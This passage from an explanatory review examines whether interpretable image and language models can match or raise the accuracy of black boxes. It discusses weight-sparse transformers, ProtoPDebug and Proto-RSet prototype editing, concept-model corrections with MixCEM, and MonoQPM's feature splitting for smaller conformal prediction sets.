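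An attention map can highlight the correct region even when the model's classification is wrong. *Neural Transformers for Intraductal Papillary Mucosal Neoplasms (IPMN) Classification in MRI images* (2022) describes a transformer that classifies pancreatic cysts. It often attended to the correct cyst in scans that it misclassified, and the researchers blame the errors on the raw data or a shortage of training examples. They may be right, but a doctor who saw the highlighted cyst would have no warning of the mistake.

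Language models show the same pattern. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a model not to use a certain word and compared the cases where it followed the instruction with those where it failed. The forbidden word in the instruction received 1.2% of the attention in the successes and 1.1% in the failures, and the words "Do not" received 0.6% in both, so the attention weights did not explain why the model succeeded or failed. The researchers describe attention as a routing signal, which shows where information can flow from but not what the model does with it.

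### Sparse weights and a measured frontier

More recent work makes the whole network sparse instead of relying on its attention. Here, "weights" means the network's adjustable numbers, not the attention weights computed for each input. During training, a weight-sparse transformer keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training goes on. Each part of the network then has few connections, which should make it easier to follow.

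*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests this on language models. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The remaining part is called a circuit, and a smaller circuit is easier to read. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Unlike a heat map, a circuit comes with a test of faithfulness, in which researchers replace the values of chosen parts with their averages and check whether the behaviour continues. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, these tests confirmed that the circuits were necessary and sufficient for the behaviours studied.

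This is one of the few cases in which researchers have measured a frontier between capability and interpretability. When they fixed the size of the network, allowing fewer non-zero weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. When they fixed the number of non-zero weights and enlarged the network, the circuits became smaller and the model predicted text better. At any given size, though, a designer still has to choose between capability and small circuits.

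*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the sparse models also need substantially more computing power to train than ordinary ones, so the 16-fold reduction compares models of similar ability but not similar training compute. It adds that keeping the circuits interpretable is still difficult beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Small circuits for simple tasks also don't show how readable the network's more complicated behaviour would be. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives some further support, finding that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks. Nobody has yet shown the same for an image classifier on CUB, which would allow a comparison with the prototype and concept models.

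## Whether interpretability can itself raise accuracy

The strongest kind of joint gain would be for interpretability itself to make a model more accurate. People inspecting the model might find and repair a fault, or correct a mistaken concept before it leads to a wrong answer. The structure that makes the model readable might also stop its features from interfering with one another. Researchers have tested all of these ideas, but rarely against a black box that received the same help.

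### Teaching a network to forget a shortcut

Rudin's team learned more about New York's electrical grid by reading their models and correcting the data than by changing algorithms. People may be able to correct prototype networks for images in a similar way, because a network that has learned a misleading shortcut may store it as a prototype. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, a tool that shows a person the training photographs that best match each prototype. If a prototype responds to something irrelevant, such as a patch of sky, the person marks it and the tool stores that patch as forbidden.

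The tool then retrains the network with an additional penalty, which is the highest similarity between any of a species' prototypes and any forbidden patch, averaged over all species. Another term rewards the network for keeping prototypes that the person approved. The process repeats until the person finds nothing more to forbid.

To test this, the researchers took five CUB species and added a square to the training photographs of three, using a different colour for each species. The test photographs had no squares, so an ordinary ProtoPNet that had learned to rely on the squares did badly. With one marked example of each square, ProtoPDebug did about as well as a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. IAIA-BL, an older method in which a person marks the relevant pixels of individual photographs, did worse even with every training photograph marked.

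ProtoPDebug therefore undid the damage but did not improve on clean data. Anyone who knew about the squares could have erased them and trained any kind of model. The prototypes helped by revealing the squares and letting three examples stand in for hundreds of marked photographs.

Bontempelli and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that CUB already contains, and chose five species with especially misleading backgrounds. Some of the first prototypes showed branches or sky. After a correction, the network sometimes learned a new shortcut, such as a chain in place of branches. Two rounds of corrections were enough to make all the prototypes acceptable, and the average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62. Accuracy and interpretability improved together for four of the five species, as F1 rose and the prototypes responded more to the bird and less to the background. However, these five species had more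 to gain than most because their backgrounds were especially misleading.

The largest improvement came in recognising COVID-19 on chest x-rays. The network had learned to use text on the scans and traces of how hospitals had taken them, which did not generalise to x-rays from other collections. Debugging raised its F1 on those x-rays from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still poor. If this is the usual F1 for the positive class, calling every test x-ray positive would score 0.51, because 597 of the 1,744 test images were positive.

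### Editing a network without retraining it

ProtoPDebug has to retrain the network after each round of feedback, which is slow and may not remove the fault. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Proto-RSet, which avoids this by working out in advance which other networks would perform about as well. The method applies co-author Rudin's idea of a Rashomon set to images.

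Finding every good ProtoPNet is impossible in practice, so Proto-RSet freezes the backbone and the prototypes of a trained network and varies only the weights of the final layer. It also lets each prototype count only towards its own species. With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, this leaves 2,000 weights instead of 400,000. The method needs a table with one entry for every pair of weights, so the restriction shrinks the table from 640 gigabytes to 16 megabytes. (Donnelly and colleagues give figures eight times as large, apparently because they counted bits as bytes.)

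Close to the best weights *w*\*, the training loss *L* is approximately

*L*(*w*) ≈ *L*(*w*\*) + ½ (*w* − *w*\*)ᵀ *H* (*w* − *w*\*),

where *H* is the table, which describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights that keep the loss below a chosen limit then form an ellipsoid around *w*\*. Removing a prototype means finding a point in the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero.

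In an invented example, two similar prototypes of one species both have a weight of 5. The lowest possible loss is 1.0, and the analyst accepts anything up to 1.1. If the weights change by *a* and *b*, suppose that the loss rises by

0.01*a*² + 0.01*b*² + 0.016*ab*.

Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the other unchanged gives *a* = −5 and *b* = 0, so the loss rises by 0.25, which is too much. If the second weight also rises from 5 to 9, the loss rises by only 0.25 + 0.16 − 0.32 = 0.09, which is acceptable, because the second prototype compensates for the missing one. Similarly, when Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype of a least auklet from a real network, the weight of another rose from 5.0 to 9.0. If no acceptable point exists, the program reports that the prototype can't be removed.

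### The user study

For the user study, the researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 out of 200 bird species and trained a ProtoPNet on all 200. They judged that 27 of its 1,509 prototypes clearly depended on the squares. They then asked people on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, to find and remove such prototypes.

The researchers kept the results of 31 of the 51 people who finished. They excluded anyone who found fewer than three of the 27 prototypes, or who removed more than two that came from photographs without squares. These 31 participants took 33.6 minutes on average and removed about 81 prototypes, three times as many as the researchers had counted as clear cases. The researchers then gave each participant's list to Proto-RSet and three other methods, and measured accuracy on photographs without squares.

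| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Set weights to zero, then retrain the final layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Set weights to zero, no retraining | Almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug and much more predictable. ProtoPDebug's average accuracy was slightly higher, but it sometimes produced a much less accurate model. It also did not always remove what people asked it to. One participant found all 27 clear cases, but 21 prototypes in the resulting ProtoPDebug model still focused on squares. The Proto-RSet model for the same participant had 7, all of which the participant had overlooked.

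But removing the shortcuts with Proto-RSet did not raise accuracy. A prototype of an orange square gets a low score on a photograph without one, so removing it changes little there. The harm probably came earlier, when the backbone learned to detect squares instead of more useful details of the birds, and Proto-RSet does not change the backbone. The study is still useful because it shows that people without training in machine learning can make a prototype network more sensible with almost no loss of accuracy.

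Donnelly and colleagues removed 9 of the 21 prototypes from a network that classifies skin lesions into seven types. The removed prototypes either matched areas outside the lesion or duplicated others, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. This is weak evidence that inspecting the prototypes helped, because in their tests on birds, cars and dogs, removing up to 100 prototypes at random also kept accuracy about the same or raised it slightly.

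Proto-RSet did not allow the removal of a tenth prototype that also seemed to focus on the wrong thing. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The network apparently depended on something that a doctor would want it to ignore. The researchers then added 25 new prototypes from random patches of the training images. They could then remove all ten suspect prototypes, along with the nine new ones that focused mainly on the background, and the resulting network had 27 prototypes and its original accuracy. The apparent trade-off had arisen because there were too few prototypes to choose from.

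### Would clean data help a black box as much?

Neither of these studies includes a black box, so they do not show whether an interpretable model gains more from repair than a black box does. If people use prototypes to find the squares in the photographs and then erase the squares, a black box retrained on those photographs should benefit too. The prototype network would then be a tool for cleaning data, and the hospital or birdwatcher could still use the black box.

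People can also look for shortcuts in a black box directly. Bontempelli and colleagues describe an existing penalty that discourages any standard neural network from using pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. This method is laborious because marks on one photograph are of little use for the next, whereas a forbidden prototype applies to every photograph. Prototypes might therefore save much work even if the final accuracy is the same.

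Prototypes also reveal only the shortcuts that people can see. In the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, the network relied on JPEG compression, but its prototypes still showed ordinary parts of birds, so participants would have had no offending prototype to remove.

A fair test would start with a prototype network and a black box trained on the same faulty photographs. One group would inspect the prototypes, and another would inspect heat maps from the black box. Both groups would have the same time to clean the data, and the researchers would then retrain both models on each cleaned set. If both models were more accurate after training on the prototype group's set, inspecting the prototypes would have raised the accuracy of the black box as well as the prototype network.

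### Correcting concepts on unfamiliar photographs

Concept models can also become more accurate when a person corrects their concepts during use. Koh and colleagues introduced these interventions along with the concept bottleneck and found that they raised accuracy even when the researchers chose which concepts to correct at random. They also created TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which each species tends to appear against a particular background during training but not in the test. A model that has learned to identify species by their backgrounds will then fail, but a person can still see the colour of a bird's crown and correct that concept.

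Correcting a model's predicted concepts should help most on unfamiliar photographs, where the model makes more mistakes. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that some of the most accurate concept models respond worst to corrections on these photographs. One of them is the concept embedding model (CEM), where a correction only chooses between two vectors that the network has computed from the photograph. Random specks on the photograph distort both vectors, so even the correct choice passes on a distorted one. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. Even with every concept corrected, CEM was much less accurate on speckled photographs than on clean ones.

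An ordinary concept bottleneck does not have this problem, because a correction replaces the score with a fixed number. Once a person has corrected every concept, the prediction no longer depends on the photograph, so the specks don't affect it. But for the same reason, the model cannot make up for missing concepts. With only a quarter of CUB's concepts, it was 56.5% accurate on normal photographs without corrections, compared with 74.4% for CEM.

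The researchers' own model, MixCEM, tries to combine the two. It represents each concept by

fixed vector + (1 − *H*(*p*)) × adjustment from the photograph,

where *p* is the predicted probability of the concept and *H*(*p*) is its uncertainty in bits. At *p* = 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the adjustment. At 0.7 it keeps 12%, and at 0.5 nothing. Unfamiliar photographs usually make the network less certain, so it relies on them less. This protection would fail on a photograph that made the network confidently wrong.

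When the researchers corrected concepts, MixCEM did about as well as the best earlier models on normal photographs and clearly better than CEM on speckled ones. On TravelingBirds with a reduced set of concepts, it was over ten points more accurate than a version of CEM designed for corrections, once the misleading backgrounds were gone and every concept was correct. Corrections do not always restore MixCEM's normal accuracy, and they cannot help if a photograph is too poor for the person to recognise the concept.

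### What the person adds

When a person corrects a model's concept predictions, part of any gain in accuracy comes from the person. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues control for this with a classifier that receives only the corrected concepts, not the photograph. They argue that a concept model should be at least as accurate as this classifier after the same corrections.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's accuracy on speckled photographs rises by 55 points, from 30% to 85%, after a person corrects ten concepts. If the control reaches 80% from those ten answers alone, the model and the photograph together have added only five points. MixCEM stayed near or above the control in most of the tests on speckled images. With incomplete concepts, it finished above the control on two datasets, so it was still using helpful information from the image. CEM and similar models sometimes fell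 below the control; in those cases, a user would have done better to ignore them and look up the concepts in a table.

CUB makes corrections look more powerful than they are, because its usual labels describe the species rather than the photograph. Correcting the model with one of these labels gives it a typical trait of the right species, even if the photograph hides that part of the bird. A birdwatcher can only report what is visible, which was enough to identify just 37.5% of birds in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues. Real corrections may also be less reliable because many concept scores do not depend on the part they name.

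A black box can use a person's answers too. Suppose it gives one woodpecker species a probability of 60% and another 40%, and a birdwatcher reports a red crown, which is found in 10% of the first species and 90% of the second. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the second species' probability rises to 0.36 / 0.42, or about 86%. This calculation needs only a table of attributes for each species. It may count the crown twice if the black box has already used it, but a black box updated this way would be a fairer baseline than one that gets no help. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* does not include this baseline in its main intervention experiments.

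A concept model should have one advantage over this combination. It displays its concept scores, so a person can notice which one is wrong and focus on correcting it. The experiments do not test this advantage, because the researchers chose the concepts to correct at random and nobody read the scores. The results show that these models can use extra information, but not that being able to inspect the models improved anyone's answers.

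People also contribute information during training. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Overcoming Interpretability and Accuracy Trade-off in Medical Imaging*, report that their concept model was more accurate than a standard network on tumours (53.4% against 51.1%) and on skin diseases (84.0% against 83.4%). An ordinary concept bottleneck was less accurate than the standard network on both. But Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's model learned from concept labels that the standard network did not have, and for the tumours these included the patient's age and gender, which are not in the image. A standard network also trained to predict those labels might have improved too, as the black box did in Koh and colleagues' experiment on CUB.

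### Five features for each class

Interpretability might also raise accuracy without human involvement, if the features that are easiest to interpret also interfere least with each other. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), an earlier design from the same group. QPM first trains an ordinary network with an additional loss term that encourages its features to respond to different things. An optimisation method then selects a small number of these features and usually assigns at most five to each class, favouring features that are associated with the class and differ from one another. Finally, the network trains further with these assignments fixed.

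Every assignment has a weight of 1, so a class's score is the sum of its features. A user can compare two birds by checking which of their five features they share. Unlike a concept bottleneck, QPM needs no attribute labels, but its features have no names.

With so few features, many classes have to share each one. On ImageNet, about 100 of the 1,000 classes use each feature on average, and it is hard to think of a visual property that matters equally to 100 kinds of object. In practice, a feature often responds to several unrelated things. If one feature responds to both gulls and sparrows, a photograph of a gull also raises the scores of all the sparrow classes, although nothing in it looks like a sparrow.

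MonoQPM splits such features after training. For each feature, it records which parts of the network's earlier layers are active on training images of the classes that use the feature. It compresses each record to a single number and checks whether the numbers form one cluster or several. If gulls and sparrows form separate clusters, MonoQPM divides the feature into a gull part and a sparrow part. For a new photograph, it keeps active only the part for the feature's highest-scoring class, so a gull photograph no longer raises the sparrows' scores.

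In a test on a mixture of CUB and Stanford Cars, many features served both birds and cars. MonoQPM separated the two in every such feature, without information about which dataset each image came from.

### Smaller sets with the same first guess

This rule never changes the class with the highest score, so MonoQPM has the same accuracy as QPM in the sense used so far. The rule helps when a model gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer. At 88% coverage, a set of candidate species would include the correct one for at least 88 of every 100 birds on average. A model could reach 100% coverage by listing every species each time, so a model is more useful if its sets are smaller at the same coverage.

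A method called conformal prediction chooses the sets. In one version, the model lists classes from most to least likely and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches a limit. Researchers set the limit using separate labelled images to get the coverage they want. The coverage guarantee holds as long as new images resemble those used to set the limit, so it would not apply to the shifted photographs in the previous experiments.

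Suppose the limit is 0.90 and the five most likely species have probabilities of 0.60, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. These add up to 0.90, so the set has five species. If splitting the features removes some false support for unlikely species, the top probabilities might become 0.72, 0.14 and 0.04, and the set would have only three species. The first guess is the same in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't change.

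On ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets at 88% coverage were 66% as large as QPM's, which substantially reduces the work for someone who has to check every candidate. But both models are interpretable, and the black box from which QPM was built does much better on ImageNet than either. The table shows fuzziness, which is roughly the number of wrong classes in a set, averaged over all levels of coverage. "Cumulative" is the method described above, and "Threshold" is a simpler one that includes every class above a certain probability. All the models use a ResNet-50 backbone.

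| Dataset and type of set | Black box | QPM | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, cumulative | 2.05 | 2.75 | 1.97 |
| CUB, threshold | 0.65 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Stanford Cars, cumulative | 1.48 | 1.92 | 1.47 |
| Stanford Cars, threshold | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet, cumulative | 5.49 | 20.46 | 16.45 |
| ImageNet, threshold | 2.15 | 9.73 | 9.33 |

As Norrenbrock and colleagues point out, MonoQPM beats the black box on birds (CUB) and cars with cumulative sets, but the lead is 4% on birds and less than 1% on cars. With threshold sets, the black box has far fewer wrong classes on every dataset. On ImageNet, MonoQPM has about three times as many wrong classes as the black box with cumulative sets and over four times as many with threshold sets.

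Simple calibration might remove even the small lead. Dividing all of a model's scores by a constant makes its probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order. On CUB, rescaling QPM's scores this way improved one type of set at the expense of the other, whereas MonoQPM improved both, so splitting the features does more than change the scale. But the black box is so far ahead on threshold sets that rescaling could improve its cumulative sets and still leave it ahead on threshold sets. A comparison with a rescaled black box would show whether MonoQPM has any advantage left.

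It is also doubtful that the smaller sets come from features that make more sense. The researchers tried a cruder method that ignores what a feature responds to and divides its classes into groups that the original network treats as similar. On Stanford Cars, this method's fuzziness with cumulative sets was 1.39 with one split per feature and 1.32 with two, both better than MonoQPM's 1.47. The researchers object that the method favours prediction by design and cannot let two groups share a concept. That is a fair criticism of it as an explanation, but the results show that a sensible grouping of classes is enough to produce much of the improvement.

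Other researchers have improved the predictions of ordinary networks by splitting neurons that respond to several things, although most neurons remained uninterpretable. Norrenbrock and colleagues likewise expect that disentangling a black-box model's features would shrink its prediction sets. If they are right, reducing interference between features can improve a model whether or not it is interpretable.
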